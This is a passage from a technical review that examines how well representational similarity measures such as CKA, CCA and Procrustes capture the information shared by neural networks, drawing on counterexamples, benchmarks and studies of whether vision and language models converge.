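The MI is infinite in both examples because the shared features are continuous and noiseless. Adding enough noise to lower the correlation between each shared feature and its copy from 1 to 0.99 makes the MI about 196 nats in the rescaling example and 1.96 nats in the shared-feature example. CKA hardly changes. It is still about 0.10 in the rescaling example and falls to 0.97 in the shared-feature example, so it is nearly ten times higher for the pair with a hundredth of the MI.

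| Quantity | Rescaling example | Shared-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| Features in common | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| MI, with correlations of 0.99 | 196 nats | 1.96 nats |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.01 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | About 1 | About 0.01 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Linear regression *R*² | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| RSA, Pearson on squared distances | 0.10 | 0.99 |
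| Mutual *k*-NN, *k* = 10, 1,000 inputs | Roughly 0.05 | Roughly 0.05 |

All the values except the MI are for exact copies. SVCCA gives the right score in the rescaling example almost by accident. The enlarged feature accounts for just over 99% of the second representation's variance, so SVCCA discards the other 99 features and bases its score on a single direction. PWCCA has a range in the second example because the directions with zero correlation can be chosen in many ways, and the choice affects the weights.

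The neighbour scores are rough calculations, but both are low, for different reasons. Rescaling a feature changes which inputs are close. In the shared-feature example, many inputs have similar values of the common feature, so the private features determine which are nearest. Mutual *k*-NN therefore gives about the same score to a pair that shares everything and a pair that shares very little.

The examples rule out reading CKA as a measure of how much information two networks share, but they don't show that CCA is right and CKA wrong. If the question is which distinctions dominate each network's geometry, 0.99 is a sensible CKA score for two networks that share a feature much larger than all their others.

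### CKA and CCA as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, offer an interpretation closer to usable information than to MI. They imagine a *target*, a list *z* of one number per input, such as the brightness of each photograph. A linear decoder tries to reproduce the target from a weighted sum of the network's units, with weights *w* that maximise

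$$\frac1n z^{\top}Xw-\frac12 w^{\top}G(X)\,w.$$

The first term rewards outputs that align with the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the choice of *G*. The best weights are *w*\* = *G*(*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*z*/*n*. Fitting a second decoder to the other network for the same target gives weights *v*\*, and the inner product of the two outputs, ⟨*Xw*\*, *Yv*\*⟩, measures how well the decoders agree.

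Harvey and colleagues then average this agreement over many random targets and normalise it so that a network's agreement with itself is perfect. Penalising the size of the weights gives exactly linear CKA. Penalising the strength of the decoder's output gives the mean squared canonical correlation, at least for networks of equal width. Mixing the two penalties gives measures in between, and one such mixture is ridge regression.

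This explains the rescaling example. When large weights are penalised, a high-variance feature is easier to decode because a small weight is enough. CKA's decoder weights each unit by its covariance with the target, so the enlarged feature passes through with 10,000 times the gain of any other and dominates the output. CCA's penalty cancels these differences in scale. An ordinary regression could recover all 100 features perfectly from either copy, and a CKA of 0.10 is no evidence against that.

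The interpretation also depends on the assumption that target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, which Harvey and colleagues use to obtain CKA and CCA exactly. Under this assumption, even two almost identical photographs of one dog have uncorrelated target values. Few real tasks are like that, and an average over all such targets can hide disagreement about the one that matters. Harvey and colleagues' framework also allows other choices, such as a single target fixed in advance or the targets on which two networks agree most and least. To test whether two networks trained on simulated gases both encode temperature, it would be better to use temperature as the target than to compute CKA.

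Even then, the score would measure what a decoder can extract, not what the network's later layers use. Harvey and colleagues treat decoding accuracy as at best an imperfect proxy for function.

### What high and low CKA scores guarantee

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that two networks can compute exactly the same function, with hidden layers related by an invertible linear map, and still have a linear CKA as close to zero as one likes. Their proof starts with a layer that needs only two features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A contains *M* copies of the first feature and one of the second. Network B contains one copy of the first and *M* of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight of a duplicated feature equally among its copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both. The duplicates nevertheless multiply that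 feature's contribution to the pairwise similarities, and

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

With one copy of each feature, the CKA score is 1. It falls to about 0.20 with 10 copies and 0.02 with 100, although every nonzero canonical correlation is 1 in all three cases. RSA has the same weakness because it also gives more weight to a feature when more units carry it.

The construction is deliberately wasteful, and it doesn't show that trained networks differ in this way. Yamins and Nayebi argue that convergence is probably inevitable among minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, where *minimal* rules out redundant units. They also define a corrected CKA that counts each essential feature once, and prove that it approaches 1 as the linear match between two such networks becomes exact. Without the correction, a low CKA is weak evidence that two networks have learned different things.

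A high score is more informative. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA of exactly 1 means that a rotation and a single rescaling turn one centred representation into the other. For scores below 1, their result limits how badly the best linear regression from *X* to *Y* can do:

$$1-R^2\le\frac{\sqrt{2r}\,\lVert\Sigma_Y\rVert_F}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Y}\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}},$$

where Σᵧ is the covariance matrix of *Y* and *r* is a rank that can be as large as the two widths added together.

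For wide layers, this guarantee is weak unless CKA is extremely close to 1. In the shared-feature example, where *r* is 198 and CKA is 0.99, the bound allows up to 99.5% of the variance to go unexplained, while the true figure is 50%. With the same rank and a similar spread of variances, CKA would have to exceed about 0.9999 for the bound to guarantee that a linear map could explain 90% of the variance. Yamins and Nayebi prove a faster rate for representations of fixed rank whose smallest variances stay well above zero, but its constant depends on the representations, so a researcher cannot determine from a CKA score alone how good the match must be.

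## Tests of the measures on cases with a known answer

Artificial examples show that a similarity score can differ greatly from the amount of information two representations share, but they don't show how often this happens with trained networks. To find out, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity they already know. They have made such pairs by training the same network twice, damaging a representation on purpose, substituting a known network for an unknown one, or controlling what two networks have in common.

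### Matching layers between twin networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, starting each from different random weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They reasoned that each layer in one copy should be most similar to the same layer in any other copy, and counted how often each measure gave that result.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
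|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

Guessing would succeed roughly one time in ten, so most versions of CCA did about as well as chance and one did much worse. This is probably because CCA is biased towards wide layers. The layers of a convolutional network differ greatly in width, so a wide layer can score higher than the correct match. The Transformer results are consistent with this explanation, since all the Transformer layers in this test had the same width and every measure did better than chance.

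The test checks only the order of the scores, so a measure that gave twin layers 0.4 and all other pairs 0.3 would pass, as would a measure with scores of 0.95 and 0.2. The test also assumes that twin networks learn similar things at the same depth, which is a mild form of the convergence claim that researchers later used CKA to support.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged the measures by whether they are *sensitive*, meaning that they respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specific*, meaning that they ignore changes that don't. They compared CKA and PWCCA with the *orthogonal Procrustes distance*, an older measure. It centres two representations, scales them to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and reports the squared distance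 that remains.

The specificity test compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA placed the seventh layer of one model further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, placing the other model's seventh layer closer than the fourth or tenth layer of the same network, while Procrustes could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

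The ranking of the measures reversed in the sensitivity test. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the damage as detected once a measure gave a larger distance between the original layer and the damaged one than between the original layer and a twin network's.

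| Measure | Components deleted before it noticed | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA emphasizes high-variance directions, which explains both its success in the first test and its failure in the second. Twin networks tend to share these directions, and the second test deletes them last. Deleting the smallest components first is therefore close to the hardest possible test for CKA. But the classifier's accuracy fell, so the small components contained information that a simple decoder could use.

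Neither test settles which differences between networks trained with different seeds are just noise, so Ding and colleagues also checked how well each measure's distances tracked differences in behaviour. One set contained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed. The copies performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shallow word-matching. The rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Some of the variation between seeds that had looked like a false alarm therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

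The three measures barely detected other differences. On a test of numerical reasoning, none had a rank correlation with behaviour above about 0.12, and for image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, the correlations were 0.06 or lower. Two networks can therefore differ in how they handle unusual inputs without any of these measures revealing the difference when computed on usual inputs.

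### Moving CKA without changing accuracy

Deleting components at least damages the representation. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also change dramatically when hardly anything useful does. They took a representation, made a copy, and moved some of the copy's points a distance *c* in one direction. If a share *ρ* of the points (at most half) stays in place, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches a fixed limit as *c* grows:

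$$\text{CKA}\to\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

Here *x̄ₛ* is the average of the points that stay, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions, which equals the number of directions when all have the same variance. The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one point away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 directions, moving one point from a typical distance from the centre to a position far from the rest would lower CKA to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points had not moved relative to one another.

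This happens because linear CKA compares dot products, and those involving one very distant point outweigh all the others. Conversely, if the same input is an extreme outlier in two otherwise unrelated representations, their CKA approaches 1. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs explained why the late layers of very large networks had looked so similar.

They also moved points in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and moved versions fell almost to zero, yet a single linear classifier still classified both with over 90% accuracy. Using an RBF kernel does not necessarily prevent this drop. In a simpler test with two clouds of points, moving one cloud reduced linear CKA to below 0.2, and RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 unless the kernel's bandwidth was very small.

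Finally, they retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% after they pushed every pair of layers towards high similarity, and 85.4% after they pushed every pair towards low similarity. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin. They hadn't specified how the network's representations should change to produce the target scores, but in the high-similarity version part of one class had moved far away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest.

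Unlike ordinary networks, these were trained to manipulate CKA scores. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. The low scores correctly reflected a change in geometry, but it would be a mistake to read them as evidence that information had disappeared.

In the same study, the early layers of a normally trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of a network that had memorised random labels and with those of an untrained network, even though their filters looked very different and linear classifiers showed that the layers were not equally useful. Early layers transform the photographs only a little, so some of this similarity probably comes from the photographs themselves.

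### Known targets and optimised noise

Neuroscientists often judge models of the visual system by how well they match recordings from neurons. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this method would identify the right model if that model were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with one of six artificial networks, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a vision transformer, and scored all six architectures against it. The correct candidate was usually the target's architecture trained from a different random seed.

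Linear regression usually gave the right architecture the highest score, but it scored a wrong one highest for several layers of three targets. For example, it scored the recurrent network CORnet-S highest when the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some other architectures scored nearly as high.

Identifying a general type of architecture was harder. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets, leaving out the exact architecture of each target. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two families for seven layers of ResNet34, seven layers of a large vision transformer and one layer of VGG13.

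Close scores for convolutional networks and transformers are a failure if the goal is to work out how a brain is wired, but they are ambiguous evidence for convergence. The scores should be close if the two kinds of network learn the same abstractions, but also if the measure is too insensitive to tell them apart. Han and colleagues knew each target's architecture but not which information it shared with the candidates.

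In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) used random noise as the candidate instead of a trained network, and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the direction of moving dots, and the variable was which of the two they were attending to.

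On recordings from that experiment, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still did worse on the optimised data than on the real recordings. Linear regression had the same problem when it was neither regularised nor tested on held-out data. No single threshold for a good score applied across measures and datasets. On one dataset, the score at which the decoder came close to its accuracy on real recordings ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For a version of Procrustes that reports an angle, that score was about 0.5 on one dataset and above 0.8 on another.

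Optimisation captured the largest principal components first, and CKA was satisfied long before the small ones were in place. Cloos and colleagues derived what happens when noise of equal variance replaces component *k*. If *λᵢ* is the variance of component *i*, then

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

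where NBS, the normalised Bures similarity, is the cosine of the Procrustes angle. Suppose a representation has two components, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and noise replaces the smaller one. CKA is still about 0.99, while NBS is 0.90 and the angular Procrustes score is 0.71. If the smaller component encoded what the monkey was attending to, a CKA of 0.99 would hide its complete loss.

The experiment used optimised noise rather than trained networks, so it shows only that a high score does not guarantee the information is present. Trained networks might rarely score highly without containing the information.

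### Varying what two networks share

The most direct tests control the shared information itself. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built artificial datasets with two *modalities*, or kinds of input, as a stand-in for images and text. Each modality contained a set of shared features and a set of its own:

$$x_1=[x_r,\,x_{u_1}],\qquad x_2=\phi([x_r,\,x_{u_2}]).$$

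The function *φ* is an invertible neural network that scrambles the second modality without losing information, and a deeper *φ* scrambles it more. The researchers trained a separate encoder on each modality to predict a label. The label always depended on the same number of features, but the researchers varied how many were unique to one modality. They called this number the *uniqueness* of the task. They used CKA to compare the two encoders.

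The highest CKA between any pair of encoders fell as uniqueness rose. This is encouraging for CKA, but the inputs had the same features in common throughout, and only the label changed. So CKA was tracking what the encoders had learned to emphasise, which is closer to the idea of a shared abstraction than the mutual information between the inputs is.

CKA also fell as *φ* became deeper, although the modalities still shared the same information. A deeper encoder could largely offset this drop when the task relied on shared features, presumably by learning to undo part of *φ*, but extra depth did not reliably raise CKA when the task relied on unique features. A low score could therefore mean that two encoders had learned different information or that one had failed to undo *φ*'s transformation of the same information, and CKA alone could not distinguish the two.

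The experiment also showed that whether networks converged as they became more capable depended on the task. Deeper encoders performed better at every level of uniqueness. Better performance went with higher CKA when the task relied on shared features, but the typical correlation between the two fell towards zero as uniqueness rose, and was sometimes negative.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then used mutual *k*-NN to compare language models with DINOv2, a family of vision models, on captioned images from Wikipedia. They deleted random characters from the text and replaced random pixels with noise to reduce the information that the captions and images shared. The highest overlap fell as the corruption increased. At 5% corruption, better-performing language models matched DINOv2 more closely, but by 25% this relationship had disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the results on artificial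 data, because deleting characters does not give the text any unique information, and the models may process such unusual inputs badly.

The correlation between CKA-style alignment and performance varied similarly across natural datasets. It was at least 0.94 when networks identified digits from images and recordings of the spoken digit, but ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 in four datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, where words, faces and voices each contribute different information. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports that when most of the useful information is specific to one modality, training the two representations to be more similar can keep raising their alignment while harming performance.

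Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the training data and the task instead. In their first experiment, pairs of networks learned the same task from datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. More overlap generally raised CKA, but not by much. According to their fitted lines, CKA rose from 0.45 to 0.57 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and from 0.80 to 0.87 for small language models trained on Shakespeare. For networks trained to reconstruct images, it was about 0.99 at every level of overlap.

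Language models with no training passages in common reached a CKA of 0.80, while classifiers with identical training data reached only 0.57. Someone who saw just the two numbers would probably guess that the language models shared more training data. Within each experiment the trend in CKA was informative, but its level depended heavily on the kind of network and data.

In the second experiment, the networks in each pair shared some classes but not others, so their overlap in data and in task varied together. As this overlap grew, CKA between the CIFAR-100 classifiers fell from about 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100 photographs, but rose on images of digits that neither network had trained on. The choice of test images can therefore reverse a trend. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the fall to a wider spread of features, which they saw in two-dimensional plots of the representations. A wider spread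 alone cannot explain the fall, because CKA is invariant to isotropic scaling, so it remains unexplained.

The third experiment is the best controlled, because both networks in a pair received exactly the same images and only the labels differed. Each of the 800,000 images combined a shape, a colour and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of them shared. At the highest level, both learned all three.

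The fitted CKA was about 0.01 at the lowest level of overlap between the tasks, 0.33 at the middle level and 0.65 at the highest. Idealised networks that encoded only the attributes in their labels, with equal variance, would score 0, 0.5 and 1. CKA rose with the overlap but was well below 1 when the tasks were identical. Mutual information between whole representations would probably have been at its maximum at all three levels.

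The number of classes also rose, from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest, so more detailed tasks might account for some of the increase. Despite the score near zero, the network trained on shapes might still have encoded the digits in directions with little variance. A decoder trained to read the digit could have tested this.

The study reports mutual information between the overlap setting and the CKA score, not between networks. The values are 0.36 for overlapping data, 0.57 for overlapping tasks and 0.75 for both together, and they measure how well the setting predicts the score. Li, Vu and colleagues take the highest value as a sign that combining the two produces the most similar representations. That doesn't follow, because mutual information ignores direction. It can be just as high when the CKA score falls steadily as overlap increases as when it rises.

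### Benchmarks of many measures

Each of these experiments covers a few measures and a few kinds of network. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 measures through six tests on networks for images, language and graphs (items and the links between them). Two tests compared the scores with differences in accuracy or individual predictions. The other four checked whether a measure could distinguish networks trained on different labels, shortcuts or amounts of altered data, and whether it rated nearby layers as more similar than distant ones.

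No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first overall for images. It is closely related to mutual *k*-NN and divides the number of common neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two sets.

Two of the tests are especially relevant to shared abstractions. In one, some networks learned the true labels while others memorised partly or wholly random ones. In the other, the researchers added a *shortcut* to the training data, an artificial feature that predicted the label. They varied how reliable it was, so that networks came to rely on it to different degrees. The table shows how well some of the measures grouped networks with the same training, for one architecture and dataset in each domain. A score of 1 is perfect.

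| Measure | Random labels: graphs | Random labels: language | Random labels: images | Shortcuts: graphs | Shortcuts: language | Shortcuts: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
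| Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

CKA perfectly separated image classifiers that relied on the shortcut to different degrees, but it did poorly on the same test with BERT. A measure that works for images may therefore not work for language. Klabunde and colleagues also caution that they could control how the networks were trained but not everything the networks learned.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judged CKA more favourably. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets by training a linear classifier on each model's representation and recording which images the classifier got right and which classes it confused. The similarity between two models' behaviour correlated on average at 0.70 with Procrustes, 0.66 with linear CKA and 0.53 with RSA, but only 0.30 with linear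 regression and 0.22 with CCA.

Some of the 19 models had random weights, which probably helped the leading measures. Untrained models behave very differently from trained ones, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate with behaviour. Procrustes separated them best, with an average gap of 3.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for CCA and linear regression. Ding and colleagues' near-zero correlations came from trained networks that differed only in their seeds and so had no such gap. Both results can be right, because CKA and Procrustes seem good at detecting large differences in behaviour but unreliable for small ones.

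### Which way the errors run

The main danger when CKA is high is *false agreement*, a high score for representations that differ in something important. Two networks may match in little besides their largest directions or a few extreme inputs. Linear regression can also produce false agreement because it is too flexible. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones with high scores. CCA produces false agreement when layers are wide and there are few inputs.

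A *false difference* is a low score for representations that hold the same information. CKA is prone to false differences when an outlier, a shifted group of points or an invertible transformation changes the geometry. Because CKA can also score too high, it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the information two networks share. PWCCA is prone to false differences because small differences between seeds weigh heavily in its score.

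When Cloos and colleagues optimised CKA and Procrustes scores together on one of their datasets, they could make CKA high while keeping Procrustes low, but not the reverse. A high Procrustes score is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a high CKA score, although Procrustes also failed to detect substantial damage to BERT.

Trends are more reliable than single scores when the architecture, data and test inputs stay fixed, as they did in the experiment with shapes and digits. But convergence claims usually rest on comparisons between models that differ in size, training data and architecture all at once. If larger models concentrate more of their variance in a few common directions, CKA will rise even if they share no additional information.

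## Comparisons of separately trained networks within one domain

Most evidence for convergence comes from observational studies that score the similarity of pairs of networks trained separately on the same kind of data, such as photographs or text. A high score may reflect a shared abstraction, but it can also have other causes, and each needs its own control.

| Other source of agreement | Design that tests for it |
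|---|---|
| The raw inputs already resemble one another in the same ways | Score untrained networks on the same inputs |
| The labels group the same inputs together | Train with random labels, or with none |
| The networks learned from the same data | Train them on different data |
| The networks have the same architecture | Compare different architectures trained on the same data |
| The measure gives wide layers high scores by chance | Shuffle the pairing of inputs |

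### Early studies, 2017 to 2019

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector CCA as a fast way to compare layers and networks. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues found that layers near the input reach their final state earlier in training than deeper layers do, so networks converge "from the bottom up". This result compares a network with its own final version, not with another network.

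Later researchers disagreed about what the paper showed about separately trained networks. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) cites it as showing that trained copies of one network are similar to each other. Kornblith and colleagues cite it as suggesting that the intermediate layers of such copies have little in common. They also cite a 2018 study that looked for groups of neurons that could reproduce each other through weighted sums and found only very small matching groups in intermediate layers. Using a new measure, CKA, they concluded instead that the layers of such copies do correspond.

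Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced PWCCA in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* and tested whether networks that generalise are more similar to one another than networks that memorise. They trained groups of image classifiers on either true labels or randomised labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. Early layers were equally similar in both kinds of group. In later layers, the generalising networks were substantially more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, and the memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to a generalising network.

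Networks can therefore agree in their early layers without being trained on true labels. In later layers, true labels seem to increase agreement, perhaps only because the generalising networks had all learned to put the same photographs in the same classes. At the output, even the memorising networks became much more similar. Google's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) attributes this to the similar predictions within each group.

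Kornblith and colleagues compared the 64-unit second-to-last layers of two CIFAR-10 networks and found that the similarities between pairs of images matched along only about 10 directions, the same as the number of classes. Identifying which of ten equally common classes a photograph belongs to takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while identifying the photograph itself among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. Two classifiers could therefore agree closely on the directions that dominate CKA while sharing little information beyond the labels.

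Morcos and colleagues compared groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks at each width. Both found that larger networks scored as more similar to each other. In the second study, linear CKA approached 1 as the layers widened, and it levelled off first in the early layers.

Greater width can raise agreement between networks without learning. A layer's similarity between two inputs is a sum over its units, and with enough random units this sum is nearly the same, up to scale, for every random seed. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, note that theories of infinitely wide networks predict that agreement rises with width. The score expected by chance also rises with width, which could contribute to the trend, especially under CCA.

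Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, so it is probably not the main cause. The finding also counts against the idea that small networks learn imperfect copies of one ideal representation that large networks approach, because an imperfect copy should resemble the ideal more than it resembles another imperfect copy.

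To test the effect of training data, they compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers were not. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the agreement in early layers seemed to require training. However, Davari and colleagues found fairly high early-layer scores for an untrained network, which makes this less certain. Both datasets also consist of small colour photographs, so the experiment varies the classes far more than the kind of image.

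### Depth, training time and unfamiliar images

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, followed pairs of networks through training. They used four convolutional architectures, with two random seeds each, trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each layer, they fitted a map from one network to the other and reported how well the mapped activations correlated with the other network's actual activations on held-out images. They used three types of map, which allowed any linear transformation, only a rotation or reflection (Procrustes), or only a reordering of units.

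Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. Rotations did nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so for twin networks on ordinary photographs, the dispute over which of these changes a measure should ignore matters little in practice. Reordering units did worse but still beat chance. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one ResNet18's activations, the highest reordering score for any ImageNet layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58. These networks therefore partly agree on what individual units encode, although vision transformers showed no such effect.

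Nearly all the agreement appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before accuracy peaked. In the earliest layers, much of it existed before training, and training sometimes reduced it slightly. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to early layers computing almost linear functions of the image even with random weights. High scores in those layers are therefore poor evidence that networks *learn* the same thing.

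Small language models from the Pythia family showed a similar pattern. Agreement between them peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), then levelled off or declined slightly, although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. At least within a single training run, this does not fit the claim that representations grow more alike as networks become more capable.

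Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architecture drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. Early convergence alone is weak evidence for this, because one epoch of ImageNet already includes more than a million labelled photographs. A network trained without labels showed the same early rise in similarity, which is stronger evidence. Morcos and colleagues' results suggest that true labels still matter in later layers, and both findings can hold if labels shape those layers early in training. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes that affect the task.

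They then tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with false colours. Early layers agreed about as well as before, but deeper layers agreed less. In deep layers, agreement was highest on the sets where the networks remained most accurate. If two networks shared an abstraction of a chair that did not depend on texture or colour, they should agree on silhouettes nearly as well as on photographs. Some of the agreement on ordinary photographs evidently depends on details that the alterations removed.

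### Vision models with different designs

Comparing twin networks cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of data. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet-1k. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method and asked how clearly each similarity measure separated the families. They quantified this with *d′*, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, in standard deviations.

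| Measure | Separation between families (*d′*) |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Someone using RSA would conclude that each family arranges photographs in its own way, while someone using SVCCA might conclude that the families are much alike. Both could be right if the families encode similar linearly decodable information in different geometries. But *d′* also falls when a measure is noisy, and Wu and colleagues describe the PWCCA and SVCCA results as noisy, without clear clusters. Linear regression might likewise separate the families weakly because it is too flexible. Wu and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

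With the measures combined, most networks trained without labels grouped together regardless of architecture. The exceptions were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. They grouped with two hybrid architectures. All 35 models had the same training data, so differences in data cannot explain these groupings, but the shared data could explain any similarity common to all the models.

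Ciernik and colleagues asked whether two models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. They computed linear CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets, ranging from everyday objects to medical scans. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A model pair's score on one dataset therefore accounts for somewhat more than half the variance in scores on another, although the absolute scores shift. Scores on aircraft photographs and medical images correlated least with scores on the other datasets.

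A high correlation here means that the ranking of model pairs by similarity is stable across datasets. It does not show that the models are converging, because all pairs could become less similar on a new dataset without changing the correlation. The ranking was most stable among models trained without labels and least stable between image classifiers and models trained on images with text. The training objective mattered more than architecture or size, but it was partly confounded with training data, since only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets.

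On datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers, pairs of models with similar accuracy tended to have high CKA. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of highly accurate models had low CKA, so high accuracy there does not require one particular geometry. The 2024 work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which compared 78 vision models, had linked competence to similarity. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that this link depends on the dataset.

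### Language models and their features

In 2026, an independent researcher compared six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The researcher used 10,000 text samples and debiased CKA, which corrects for the above-zero scores that unrelated representations get under ordinary CKA. For each pair of models, the researcher compared nine layers of one with nine of the other.

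| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The agreement between families is weak but not due to chance, since none of 500 random shufflings of the inputs scored as high as the real pairings. The score of 0.91 within the Llama family is limited evidence of convergence because it came from the first layers compared, where the models have done little processing, and because both models divide text into tokens in the same way. Meta also made both by pruning a larger Llama model, so they did not learn independently. This shared ancestry could also explain the score of 0.89 in the last layers. The families differ in data, tokenization and architecture, so the test cannot show which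 difference lowers the score.

A layer mixes many concepts, so two models might share particular concepts even if their layers look different overall. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Each feature has a direction in the layer's activation space and ideally stands for one concept, such as an emotion or a month.

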